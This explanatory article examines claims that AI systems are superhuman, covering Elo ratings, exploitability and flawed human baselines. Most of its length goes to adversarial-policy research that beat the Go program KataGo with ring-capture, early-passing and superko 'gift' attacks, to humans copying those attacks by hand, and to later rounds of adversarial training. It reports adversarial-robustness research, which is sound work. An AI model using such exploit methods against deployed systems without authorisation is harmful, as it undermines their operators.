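# How durable are claims that an AI system has surpassed human performance

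## What does it mean to say that an AI system has surpassed humans?

A superhuman claim is a statement that an AI system performs a task better than the best humans, or better than a stated human baseline. The baseline is the human score used for comparison, together with the people, conditions and scoring that produced it. The best-known early claim dates from 1997, when IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Later claims covered the board game Go, video games, reading comprehension tests and, more recently, driving. Many of these claims still stand, but others have been refuted, in a few cases because a person or program found a simple way to beat a system that had beaten champions.

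The word "superhuman" has no settled meaning, so readers have to look at the evidence behind a claim to know what it amounts to. In 2023 the AI company Google DeepMind presented a scale, Levels of AGI, that counts a system as superhuman only if it outperforms every human. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a version of the scale that places Deep Blue one level lower, among systems at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults, along with AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, cites the AlphaGo work as a convincing demonstration of superhuman performance.

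### Four kinds of evidence

Some claims that an AI system has surpassed humans rest on a match against a champion. AlphaGo, for example, beat Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. The human opponent in such a match is clearly strong and wants to win. But five games is a small sample, and a week gives a champion little time to find an unfamiliar program's weaknesses.

**Ratings.** A rating draws on many more games. The usual system, Elo, comes from chess and gives each player a number that rises with wins and falls with losses. If one player's number is higher by *d*, the predicted chance that this player wins is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), so a lead of 400 points predicts about ten wins for every loss. A well-known claim based on ratings comes from StarCraft II, a real-time strategy video game. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the company's program played anonymously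 on the public game server and ranked above 99.8% of active players. This ranking does not establish how the program would do against the very best players.

Rating each player with a single number, as Elo does, works only if skill is transitive, meaning that whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) describes Go programs that broke this rule. Two were versions of AlphaGo, one built around its value network, which estimates who is winning, and the other around its policy network, which proposes moves. The value version won 70% of its games against the policy version, the policy version won all of its games against a rival program, Zen, and Zen won 60% of its games against the value version. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023)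 notes that such cycles, known as non-transitivity, also appear in records of human chess, the game for which Arpad Elo designed the system.

**Test scores.** The system and the humans separately answer questions from a fixed collection, and someone compares their totals. SuperGLUE, a set of ten English language-understanding tasks, was the standard example for some years. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) reports that the human baseline ranked eighth on SuperGLUE's public leaderboard at the time.

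Some claims that an AI system has surpassed humans rest on its record in real use. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with 0.01 crashes involving serious injury or death per million miles. That rate is about 95% lower than the company's benchmark of 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. The benchmark represents an average driver, so the figures support a claim that the cars are safer than people usually are, but they do not compare the cars with the most careful human drivers.

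### Average case and worst case

All this evidence bears mainly on average-case performance, or how well a system does against the opponents or inputs it usually meets. Worst-case performance is how well it does against the opponent or input that suits it least. A large gain in the average does not necessarily improve the worst case. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They built an opponent that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games when KataGo ran at superhuman settings, although amateurs could beat that opponent.

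The two measures can give very different results. Suppose a game has no draws and its players use 100 styles of play, all equally common. A program always beats 99 of the styles and always loses to the other one. It wins 99% of its games against the field, which corresponds to a lead of almost 800 points by Elo's formula, but it loses every game to an opponent who knows which style to use.

Ordinary testing could easily miss this. If a tester drew five opponents at random, about 95 times in 100 none of them would use the style that beats the program. A player who uses that style need not be good, since a style that works against this program may lose to all the others.

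### Best response and exploitability

Game theory has exact terms for the worst case. A strategy is a complete rule for how to play, covering every situation that can arise. If one player's strategy is held fixed, the best response is the strategy that scores highest against it. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, there is also a value of the game: the payoff a player can expect when both sides play perfectly. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) gives the standard definition of exploitability, which in simplified notation is:

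exploitability(*s*) = *b*(*s*) − *v*

Here *s* is the strategy being evaluated, *b*(*s*) is the payoff of the best response against it, and *v* is the value of the game to the player making that response. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines the same quantity from the perspective of the player using the strategy, as the value of the game to that player minus the strategy's worst-case payoff. A perfect strategy has an exploitability of zero, because an opponent gains nothing by knowing it in advance.

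In rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, the value of the game is 0. A player who always chooses rock loses a point every round to an opponent who always chooses paper, so the exploitability of "always rock" is 1 − 0 = 1. A player who chooses at random has an exploitability of 0. But as Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability*, the random player only breaks even against "always rock", even though that strategy is easy to beat.

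In the example of the 100 styles, suppose a win counts 1 and a loss 0, and the players swap sides so that perfect play earns each of them ½. The best response wins every game, so the program's exploitability is 1 − ½ = ½, the highest possible. A program that resigned on its first move would be equally exploitable. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess player with one losing line is clearly better than one who always resigns, yet both are maximally exploitable. They propose also measuring how much training an attacker needs to find the winning line.

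Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) take a similar view in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and use three tests of a robust program. It should not make game-losing blunders that a human would avoid. An attacker should need a great deal of computing to learn to beat it. More speculatively, the program should be able to overcome its weaknesses efficiently when it has more computing power during play.

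A match between two programs can understate how exploitable one of them is. Timbers and colleagues used a common method to train a program to play Leduc poker, a miniature version of the game used in research, and set it against a nearly perfect player. It lost by an average of 0.72 points a game. A best response, the strategy that wins the most against that particular program, would have taken about 2.4 points a game, slightly more than it could take from a player choosing moves at random. The nearly perfect player won less because it did not target its opponent's particular mistakes. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests against fixed opponents can also favour brittle programs, which have learned those opponents' quirks but remain exploitable themselves.

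For most interesting games, nobody can calculate exploitability exactly, because finding a true best response requires searching the whole tree of possible play. That is barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, with about 10^14 decision points, and infeasible for Go, with about 10^170. Researchers instead train an attacker and measure how much it wins, which gives a lower bound on exploitability. A successful attack therefore proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that none does. When Timbers and colleagues attacked their own chess program, the attacker beat an early version but failed against later ones. They suspected that it had never won a game it could learn from, so the later versions may still have had weaknesses.

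### Self-play, frozen systems and adversarial policies

Many of the strongest game programs learn through self-play, which means playing against copies of themselves. IBM's TD-Gammon learned backgammon this way in 1992, and AlphaGo's successors learned Go and chess the same way. A copy is a demanding opponent, but it tends to have the same blind spots as the program it is training.

Developers often freeze a system after training, which means it does not learn from its losses while someone is attacking it. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) explains that validating a model and then freezing it is standard practice in safety-critical work, because it prevents further training from introducing new faults. But fixing one player's behaviour also turns a two-player game into a one-player problem, which an attacker can work on by trial and error for as long as the budget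 lasts.

An adversarial policy is an agent trained only to beat one target system, using legal moves. Gleave and colleagues trained several against simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner had to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. The adversarial blocker never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions and won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time, so seeing the blocker's body was causing it to lose.

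The blocker had found an exploit, a repeatable way to make a strong system fail that does not depend on being better at the task. Non-transitivity helps distinguish an exploit from superior skill. Wang and colleagues looked for a cycle in which the attacker beats the target, the target beats an ordinary player, and that player beats the attacker. Without such a cycle, the attacker might be the stronger player.

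### How claims fail, and how some come true late

Some claims fail because the human baseline was too weak. Researchers who train programs on Atari video games have long reported scores on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a particular human baseline. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) found that human world records had a median of about 4,400% on that scale. Rainbow, a well-known program of the time, had a median of about 200%, which was twice the baseline but far below the world records. SuperGLUE, a language benchmark, had a similar problem. Declerck and colleagues report that the human score for one of its reading tasks came from online workers who earned an average of $3.60 an hour.

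According to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), a baseline covering all ages and states of health may be easier for an AI system to meet than one drawn from healthy, educated adults, so widening the sample does not necessarily produce a stronger baseline. Stronger baselines are possible but cost more. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose research experiments, recruited 24 people with relevant research experience and paid them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours before they began. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

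In other cases the conditions favoured the machine. On one SuperGLUE task, humans answered 100 questions, about 3% of the test set, while the AI systems answered all of them. In programming contests, the machine's advantage is speed. *ALE-Bench* (2025) found that OpenAI's o4-mini-high had a rating in the top 11.8% of human contestants. It argued, however, that such ratings probably overstate the skill of AI systems, because they can write and test far more candidate solutions in a short contest than a person can. Google DeepMind tried to avoid this objection in StarCraft by restricting its program, which had to view the game through a camera, as people do, and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. A professional player approved the restrictions.

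The conditions of a comparison can also put the machine at a disadvantage. Waymo has to report even minor contacts, whereas an estimated 32% of injury crashes among human drivers are not reported to the police. Waymo corrects for this underreporting in its overall injury figures but not in its serious-injury figures, and it concedes that no perfect like-for-like comparison exists.

An exploit damages a claim in a different way, because the original evidence may still be good. The baseline may have been strong and the conditions fair, and the program may still beat nearly everyone who plays it in the ordinary way. The exploit refutes the claim that no human can beat the program, but not a claim about its average-case performance. People who claim superhuman performance seldom specify which they mean.

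Finally, a premature claim may later become true. After the match in Seoul, the case that AlphaGo was better than every human rested on five games against one player, Lee, who won one of them. Between 29 December 2016 and 4 January 2017, a newer version, Master, played professionals online and won 60 games in a row. The claim had gone beyond the evidence in March, but it needed little correction ten months later. However, Master's wins don't establish how the version that played Lee would have done against the same opponents.

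## How was a champion-beating Go program defeated by a weak player?

After AlphaGo's matches, programmers outside Google DeepMind built Go programs that anyone could download. In 2022, Wang and colleagues defeated the strongest of these, KataGo, with a program that amateurs could beat. People who studied that program's games then learned to beat KataGo themselves.

### The rules that matter here

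Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. A stone never moves once it is on the board. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, they capture the group and remove it from the board.

A player can pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. The player who controls more of the board then wins. Human players usually stop before playing out every capture. They agree on which stones are "dead", meaning their owner could not save them, and remove those stones before counting.

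The weaker player takes Black and starts with extra stones on the board, called handicap stones. Two stones are worth a lead of about 17 or 18 points, and nine are an enormous advantage.

### AlphaGo's one loss

AlphaGo had an unassailable 3–0 lead over Lee Sedol by 12 March 2016 (Fortune, 2017). Lee then won the fourth game, which players remember for his 78th move. The website Live in the Future calls that move the most celebrated in modern Go. It was one strong move in one position, though, and Lee lost the fifth game. His win proved that AlphaGo was beatable in 2016 but did not give anyone a repeatable way to beat it.

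Master, a later version of AlphaGo, beat Ke Jie, then the world champion, during its unbeaten run online. In 2017 Ke lost a formal match to AlphaGo 3–0 without a handicap, losing the closest game by half a point.

### How the researchers trained the attacker

David Wu released KataGo in 2019. By the time of the attack, it had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single V100, a graphics chip used in data centres. The evidence that it was better than professionals was strong but indirect. Another program, ELF OpenGo, had won all 20 games it played against four of the world's top 30 professionals, and KataGo had overtaken ELF OpenGo after less than 4% of that training. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, so a successful attack would suggest that many other systems were vulnerable too.

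KataGo combines a neural network with a search, as AlphaGo did. The network proposes likely moves and estimates each side's chance of winning. The search follows the more promising moves further ahead and applies the network to each new position it reaches. KataGo's number of visits is the number of positions it examines before each move. Without search, it played at about the level of a top-100 European player. The researchers estimated that with 4,096 visits it was much stronger than any human.

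The attacker could submit any position to KataGo's network and read the output, but it could not see the network's internal weights. During games it could only place stones or pass, like any other player. KataGo did not change during the attack. These conditions are realistic, because anyone who can run a copy of a program has the same access.

The attacker trained by playing against KataGo rather than through self-play, and it learned only from its own turns. It began with a random network that knew nothing about Go. The researchers had to start this way because they had ruled out copying KataGo's network, but they also thought a beginner was more likely to find KataGo's particular weaknesses, whereas a copy of a strong player might just have become a stronger player.

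The attacker also searched differently. A normal Go program looks ahead assuming that its opponent would choose the same moves it would. That is reasonable in self-play, but it hides the opponent's mistakes. If one obvious reply makes a move terrible, a normal search finds that reply and abandons the move. The attacker's search used KataGo's own network to predict the reply, so the move remained attractive if the network gave the obvious reply a low probability.

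For most of the work, the researchers used an approximate form of this prediction, which took KataGo's replies straight from its network as if KataGo did no searching. They also tried an exact form, which ran KataGo's full search for every predicted reply. This multiplied the computation by KataGo's number of visits, so it was practical only when that number was small.

An untrained attacker would lose almost every game against KataGo and have few wins to learn from, so Wang and colleagues started it on easier opponents. Because KataGo's developers had published networks from every stage of its training, the attacker could begin against an early one and move on to a stronger one each time its win rate passed a set threshold. Later the researchers made KataGo harder to beat by letting it search more. The attacker could also learn from its defeats, because networks of this type are trained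 to predict other things besides the winner, such as which player will end up owning each point.

The researchers tracked how much computation the attacker used as well as its wins. Without a limit on computation, they could have trained an ordinary Go program for longer than KataGo had trained and counted that as an attack.

### The passing attack

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. Its training took 20.4 days of V100 time, or 0.13% of KataGo's.

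In one typical game, the attacker secured a single corner and left some stones scattered around the much larger area that KataGo controlled. A human would have regarded the scattered stones as dead. KataGo passed, the attacker passed too, and the game ended. The programs used the Tromp-Taylor rules, which were written for computers and do not remove dead stones before scoring. Under these rules, an empty area scores only if all the stones around it are the same colour. KataGo's area still had enemy stones in it, so its empty points did not count, and the attacker won with its corner.

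A Go player could fairly object that KataGo had won these games in all but a technical sense, since human opponents would have removed the dead stones and given KataGo the victory. KataGo had trained under the Tromp-Taylor rules and was set to use them, which partly answers the objection because it made passing early a real mistake. But the attack also worked only when KataGo searched very little or not at all. When KataGo used just eight visits, the attacker won 15% of its games with the form of prediction that took less computation and 88% with the exact one. On this evidence alone, the weakness might have been an oddity of scoring in a program running far below full strength.

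Wang and colleagues responded to the objection by adding a rule that prevented KataGo from passing until its only remaining moves were inside territory it could not lose. The rule hardly changed KataGo's strength. Without search, the patched program won 456 of 1,000 games against the original. The passing attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. The researchers then repeated the whole attack against the patched KataGo.

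### The cyclic attack

The second attacker led KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captured the group, so it did not need a scoring loophole.

To capture a ring, an opponent has to fill all its liberties, inside and outside, which takes many moves. A competent human would notice the danger and use the time to connect the ring to a safe group or capture some of the stones around it. KataGo generally didn't defend the ring until it was too late. For most of the game, its network put its chance of winning above 99%, and this estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. The attacker's own estimates were less confident and changed much more slowly. Losing so many stones at once left KataGo with no realistic chance of winning.

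The attack continued to work when KataGo searched far more than it needed to in order to beat professionals. Wang and colleagues report these results, in which "patched" refers to the rule against early passing:

| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Games | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | Original | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
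| 4,096 | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Original | 50 | 72% |

Ten million visits per move would be impractical for most purposes. They take more than an hour on a high-end home computer, and ELF OpenGo used about a hundredth as many in its games against professionals. The attacker used 600. More visits did not help it and may have made it play worse, so it was not winning by looking further ahead than KataGo.

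With only fifty games, the 72% result is consistent with a true win rate anywhere between about 58% and 83%. Even at the low end of that range, the attacker was winning more often than not. The table also shows that search gave KataGo some protection, since the attacker's win rate fell as the number of visits rose.

Finding this attack took about 2,223 days of V100 GPU time, more than 100 times as much computing as the passing attack. Judged by how much computing an attacker needs, the patch had made KataGo more robust, but learning to beat KataGo still took only about 14% of the computing used to train it.

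Judging by the scores, the attacker also seems to have had almost no other way to win when the ring failed. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists ten sample games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. None was close. The attacker won eight by margins of between 47.5 and 133.5 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5 points.

### The attacker's losses to a beginner

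Tony Wang, a researcher on the project and a Go novice, played both attackers to check that they were not simply better at Go than KataGo. According to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, he beat the cyclic attacker twice, by 65.5 and 36.5 points, and the passing attacker twice by more than 250 points.

These games were an imperfect test because the attacker's search predicted Wang's replies as though Wang were KataGo. The researchers doubted that the attacker would have won even with a more accurate model of Wang, since the attack worked poorly even against KataGo's own early networks. They also ran the cyclic attacker for a month on KGS, a public Go server, where other novices beat it. These wins completed the non-transitive cycle that the researchers had looked for.

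### Beating other programs, and beating them by hand

The cyclic attacker had trained only against KataGo. Without further training, it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs. Those rates are low, but a player that loses to novices would ordinarily win no games against such programs. The attacker was also at a disadvantage because it still used KataGo's network to predict their replies, although they play differently from KataGo.

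People were better at transferring the attack to other programs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then used the same idea without a computer's help. He won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, and also beat both Leela Zero and a newer KataGo network at 100,000 visits. The attacker had learned to beat KataGo in particular, but Pelrine understood why the attack worked and could adjust when a program replied differently.

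Pelrine also won 14 of 15 games on KGS against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on the server. He lost the other game even though he captured the ring as planned, because the program had enough points elsewhere.

Pelrine then gave the same program nine handicap stones and still won. A top professional with that advantage would beat any opponent, human or machine, almost every time. The result shows how little the program's ordinary skill mattered once the attack was under way.

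The researchers chose which of these games to publish, and some of the results are based on a single game. But other players have since repeated the attack by hand against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and two further programs, FineArt and Sai. David Wu, KataGo's creator, independently confirmed both weaknesses. His team began training KataGo on ring positions in December 2022, with mixed results.

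These human wins remove a possible objection to the original experiment, which is that the attacker could query KataGo's network millions of times and few real opponents could do the same. Pelrine needed only some game records. An attacker could therefore find a weakness in a publicly available program and then use it against a private one.

### Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match in Seoul. He won by playing good Go, without the ring or any similar trick, but the terms heavily favoured him. He took Black in every game and started with two handicap stones.

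*韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家), gives the other conditions. Shin had five hours per game and then a single 30-second overtime period, while KataGo had to make each move within 20 seconds. KataGo ran on four Nvidia RTX 3090 consumer graphics cards with 96 gigabytes of memory in total. It also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), from the Chinese newspaper Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报).

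These limits gave Shin much more thinking time than KataGo. The second game lasted 290 moves by most accounts, so KataGo made about 145 and could have used no more than about 48 minutes. The game took 4 hours and 50 minutes, and Shin used almost all the remaining time.

Shin lost the first game, on 17 July. The two stones gave him an estimated 99% chance of winning at the start, but KataGo played unexpected moves in the opening. His chances began to fall after move 70, and by move 102 KataGo was ahead. He resigned after 245 moves.

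Two days later Shin won by 4.5 points. He began with a long standard sequence that settled almost a quarter of the board within 53 moves, which left KataGo less space to catch up. He was still comfortably ahead after move 150. Then he attacked a large white group in the centre, which gained him points but complicated the position. His estimated chance of winning fell to 89% before he found the right moves. Shin said afterwards that at one stage he thought he would lose.

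In the deciding game, on 21 July, Shin avoided fighting, built a large area from the top of the board towards the centre, and won by 11.5 points, according to *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网). Guancha values Shin's two stones at 18.5 points, while Yangcheng Evening News values them at about 17.

Shin began each game about 18.5 points ahead. He won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, so KataGo gained about 14 points on him in one and 7 in the other, while using much less time. These gains are hard to reconcile with Shin being the stronger player, though they do not measure the difference in skill exactly, since a player who is ahead will often give up a few points to keep the position simple.

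His victory was still a surprise. Guancha cites South Korean reports that KataGo had an overwhelming record against professionals who received two stones, and that people in the Go world thought even one win for Shin would be a success. Shin blamed his first loss on copying the way AI programs play, which had led to heavy fighting. Live in the Future quotes him as saying it was far more important "to build the board according to my own style."

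Some reports overstated the result. In September, PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* described Shin as the first human to defeat KataGo, but Pelrine and others had beaten it years earlier without a handicap. IT Home more accurately described Shin as the first professional to beat KataGo with two stones in an official game.

### Ke Jie's remarks

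A month after Shin's match, Ke Jie, who had lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people could now beat the best Go programs by pretending to be hopeless at the game. The fullest report is 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a post by a Chinese business news account, which is not an ideal source. It quotes Ke as saying that such wins come from a bug in the program, not real strength, and are possible even after giving the program nine stones.

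Ke was probably describing the attack that Wang and colleagues had found. He said that researchers first used a very weak program to beat a strong one and then found that humans could do the same, as happened with KataGo. The nine stones also match Pelrine's game. Ke mentions no games of his own in the post, so his remarks are better read as a champion's endorsement of the earlier findings than as new evidence.

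They also make the attack sound easier than it is. In Ke's account, the human plays chaotically and the program follows along, gradually wearing itself out. But playing badly is not enough to beat KataGo. Wang and colleagues tried several simple scripted strategies, and none worked well against the patched program, although one that played along the edge of the board won almost half its games as White against the original. The cyclic attack requires a player to get KataGo to build a particular shape and then surround that shape without prompting the program to defend it, and Pelrine, who did this consistently, was an expert.

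Ke added that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about the bug in 2017. Nobody can check this, because Google DeepMind never released the program. AlphaGo plausibly had a similar weakness, since Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo followed the published designs of its successors and both lost to the cyclic attack. Wang and colleagues also point to an experiment by Timbers and colleagues, who tested an attacker against a copy of AlphaZero, one of those successors. The attacker won 90% of its games when the copy played without search and 65% when the copy used 800 visits. But a weakness in similar programs does not prove that Ke would have won.

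### Are there any superhuman Go programs?

The wins by hand led to the claim that "there are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs." This is correct if a superhuman program has to outperform every human, as Google DeepMind's scale requires. The KataGo of early 2023 did not meet that standard, because Pelrine beat a strong version of it 14 times out of 15. Several other leading programs lost to the same attack.

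It is fair to count Pelrine's wins, even though they depended on a trick, because he followed the rules and the object of Go is to win. If a human champion lost to the same trick in almost every game, without giving the opponent a handicap, few people would still call that champion unbeatable.

Shin's match is evidence against the claim that no Go program is better than the best humans. Shin, the top-ranked player, needed two extra stones and several more hours of thinking time to win two games out of three, and his supporters would have been pleased with one win. In ordinary play KataGo is clearly stronger than any human, which is what most people had meant by calling it superhuman.

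KataGo is superhuman in its average-case performance but not in its worst case. An expert who knew the trick could give a version of KataGo a nine-stone handicap and win, while the best player in the world, playing normally, lost a game to KataGo even with a two-stone handicap in his favor. The two results involved different versions of the program on different equipment, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

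However, nobody has tested humans in the same way. Wang and colleagues could play against an unchanging copy of KataGo as often as they liked, whereas Shin would remember the first loss and play differently in the next game. Top professionals may have blind spots that a sufficiently patient attacker could find. Still, the experiments show that KataGo had a weakness that ordinary human players do not share, and that it could not correct this weakness during a match.

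Humans found the weakness only with help. Many professionals and amateurs had used KataGo to practise and to analyse their games since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited it. One reason may be that players had learned to trust the program. Yangcheng Evening News observes that when an AI program leaves a weak group undefended, human opponents tend to assume that it has an answer. That assumption is usually sensible, but it was wrong for the ring, and a player who acted on it would never have tried the attack.

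## Could the weakness in Go programs be repaired?

KataGo's developers were the first to try to repair the weakness that the cyclic attack exploits. Tseng and colleagues later tested that defence and two that they built themselves. With a moderate amount of search, all the defended programs beat the original attacker almost every time, but they lost to attackers trained against them. The repair had looked easy because the attack exploits one kind of mistake, which a Go player can easily teach a novice to avoid. Attackers in Go can also make only legal moves, and a program should not have to play worse in general to resist them.

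### Three measures of robustness

Tseng and colleagues judged the repairs by their three tests of robustness. Each has an exact definition, and a program can do well on one and badly on another.

Human robustness concerns blunders that a human would avoid. In the formal test, a hypothetical all-knowing observer watches the program play and can hand any decision to a human of ordinary skill. The program fails if the human would consistently and deliberately get a much better result, without hindsight. The observer chooses the moment because the human would otherwise have to guess when a blunder was coming. The word "deliberately" excludes luck. For example, some beginners waste moves capturing stones that are already dead, which might foil an attack by accident, but they would lose that protection as they improved.

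A Go program's training-compute robustness is the least compute needed to train an attacker that wins a given share of games against it while using no more compute per move than the program does. Nobody can find this minimum, because there are too many ways to train an attacker. Each successful attack shows only that the minimum is no higher than the compute used to train that attacker. For an attacker that wins half its games, the minimum cannot exceed the compute used to train the program, since a copy of the program would do that well. Tseng and colleagues therefore often give an attacker's training compute as a percentage of the program's.

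Inference-compute robustness is how quickly a program's results against an attacker improve as it searches more. The natural baseline is a copy of the program with a fixed amount of search. If the program needs more search to beat the attacker than to beat this copy, extra search is not correcting its mistakes efficiently.

### Training on ring positions

KataGo's developers used adversarial training, which means training a system on attacks found against it. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. Online players then found other ring positions that KataGo misjudged. The developers added these too, and the share of games that began from such positions grew to a few tenths of a percent.

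They had good reason to expect this to work. Early versions of KataGo had misplayed the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult corner opening, and the developers eventually fixed the problem by adding positions from it to the training.

Progress on the rings was slower at first. KataGo's creator, David Wu, posts on a Go forum as lightvector. In an early progress report in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, he said that the newest network had improved mainly in positions close to the final capture. Later networks would have to learn the earlier stages by working backwards from there, and in the meantime KataGo was probably "still quite exploitable."

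The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that KataGo's May 2023 network won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original attacker without any search. But Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further against that network, and it won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits. The repair therefore worked well against the old attacker but much less well against an adaptive attack, which is one retrained against the defended system.

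Tseng and colleagues repeated the exercise on the strongest network from December 2023, which had received more than three times as much adversarial training. They trained the attacker for a further 1,098 days of V100 time, updating its target as new KataGo networks came out. The attacker won 65% of its games when the network used 4,096 visits, and 27% when it used 65,536, which is about a thousand times the 64 visits they estimate it needs to play at a superhuman level.

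In February 2024 Wu added positions from these games to KataGo's training. By May the same attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained the attacker from May 2023 against the May 2024 network. After only 293 more V100 GPU-days, it won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. They stopped while it was still improving because training games against deeper search had come to require too much compute.

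The new attacker found a larger, oblong ring. Pelrine copied this attack by hand and beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. The previous attacker's method was more intricate, forming nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, and Pelrine failed more than 20 times before it worked at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues suspect that adversarial training had left fewer workable attacks, so the previous attacker ended up with a narrow one. If so, the oblong ring shows that an easier attack was already available.

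### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also looked for weaknesses in KataGo that did not involve rings. They took a version of the original attacker from early in its training, before it had discovered the ring, and trained it against the December 2023 network. The resulting attacker won 91% of its games at 512 visits, and training it took about 6% as much computing as training KataGo.

The attack depends on a rule called superko, which forbids a move that would recreate an earlier board position. KataGo needlessly plays a stone that lets the attacker capture two. KataGo could normally take one stone back, but here that would repeat an earlier position, so the move is illegal. The attacker has arranged the board so that this revives one of its own dead groups, and KataGo loses far more than two stones.

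This mistake is strange because KataGo trained under superko rules, and its network receives a marker on every move those rules forbid. The gift would not have helped KataGo even without the rule. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions did not change with the version of superko in force. His best guess was that the network had overgeneralised. Similar shapes are fairly common in normal games, where the moves come in a different order and the gift does no harm.

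The gift attack is weaker than the cyclic one. Its consequences appear within two or three moves, so modest extra search usually finds them, and the attacker's win rate drops sharply above 1,024 visits. Pelrine could make it work by hand at one visit but not at 256 or 512. He had to make the gift attractive enough for KataGo to consider, without drawing so much of its search to that part of the board that it found the refutation.

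After Wu added gift positions to the training, this attacker won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network. Tseng and colleagues did not train a new gift attacker against that network, so it is unclear whether the repair covers the whole weakness or only the version they had found. Wu also found that older networks misjudged the same positions, so the work on rings did not introduce the flaw.

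### Nine rounds of attack and repair

KataGo's developers had responded to attacks as they appeared. For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues automated this process, starting from the undefended 2022 network and the original attacker. In each round they trained the program against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the repaired program. During repairs, 18% of the games were against the attacker, a far larger share than KataGo's developers used. The rest were self-play, which preserved the program's general skill.

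In each round, the program quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the latest attacker at 256 visits, and it could still beat the attackers from earlier rounds. But it rarely reached 100%, and with only four visits it stayed vulnerable throughout. Over nine rounds, the repairs took 282 days of V100 time and the attacks took 5,114, about 18 times as much. The computing time needed to find new attacks limited the number of rounds.

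The ninth attacker, which trained against the final program, won 90% of its games at low search, 59% at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training the attacker, including all the earlier rounds and the original attack, took 26% as much computing as training the program.

But this attacker had met every intermediate version of the program, which a real opponent would not have. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained another attacker against only the final version. They started it from the same early checkpoint as the gift attacker, and it still ended up with a ring attack. They called it the "atari" attacker, after the Go term for a stone that the opponent can capture on the next move, because it leaves many of its own stones in that state. In a typical loss, KataGo could have saved its ring by capturing any one of several such stones, but it filled one of the ring's last liberties instead.

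The atari attacker won 81% of its games at 512 visits after 1,401 days of V100 time, about 5% of the compute used to train the program. At 256 visits it passed a 60% win rate after about 500 days, sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the undefended network. But it won only 4% at 4,096 visits, and further training did not help. Another new attacker, which opens by passing several times, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096, and its training took about 9% as much compute as the program's.

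These attackers used 600 visits, so they might have won simply by searching more than a program limited to 512. When Tseng and colleagues reduced the attackers' search to 64 visits, the gift attacker and the two new ones still won between 55% and 91% of their games.

The 4% and 5% results are the best evidence that any of the repairs worked. They show that someone starting without the intermediate versions could not easily beat the program when it searched deeply. Such an attack does exist, though, since the ninth attacker had one. An attacker that stalls may also improve later. The original one made little progress for several hundred days of V100 time before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

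The repaired program had also become slightly weaker at ordinary Go, though it was still far stronger than any human. At 4,096 visits, it lost 66% of its games to the network it had started from, a gap of about 107 Elo points.

### A different kind of network

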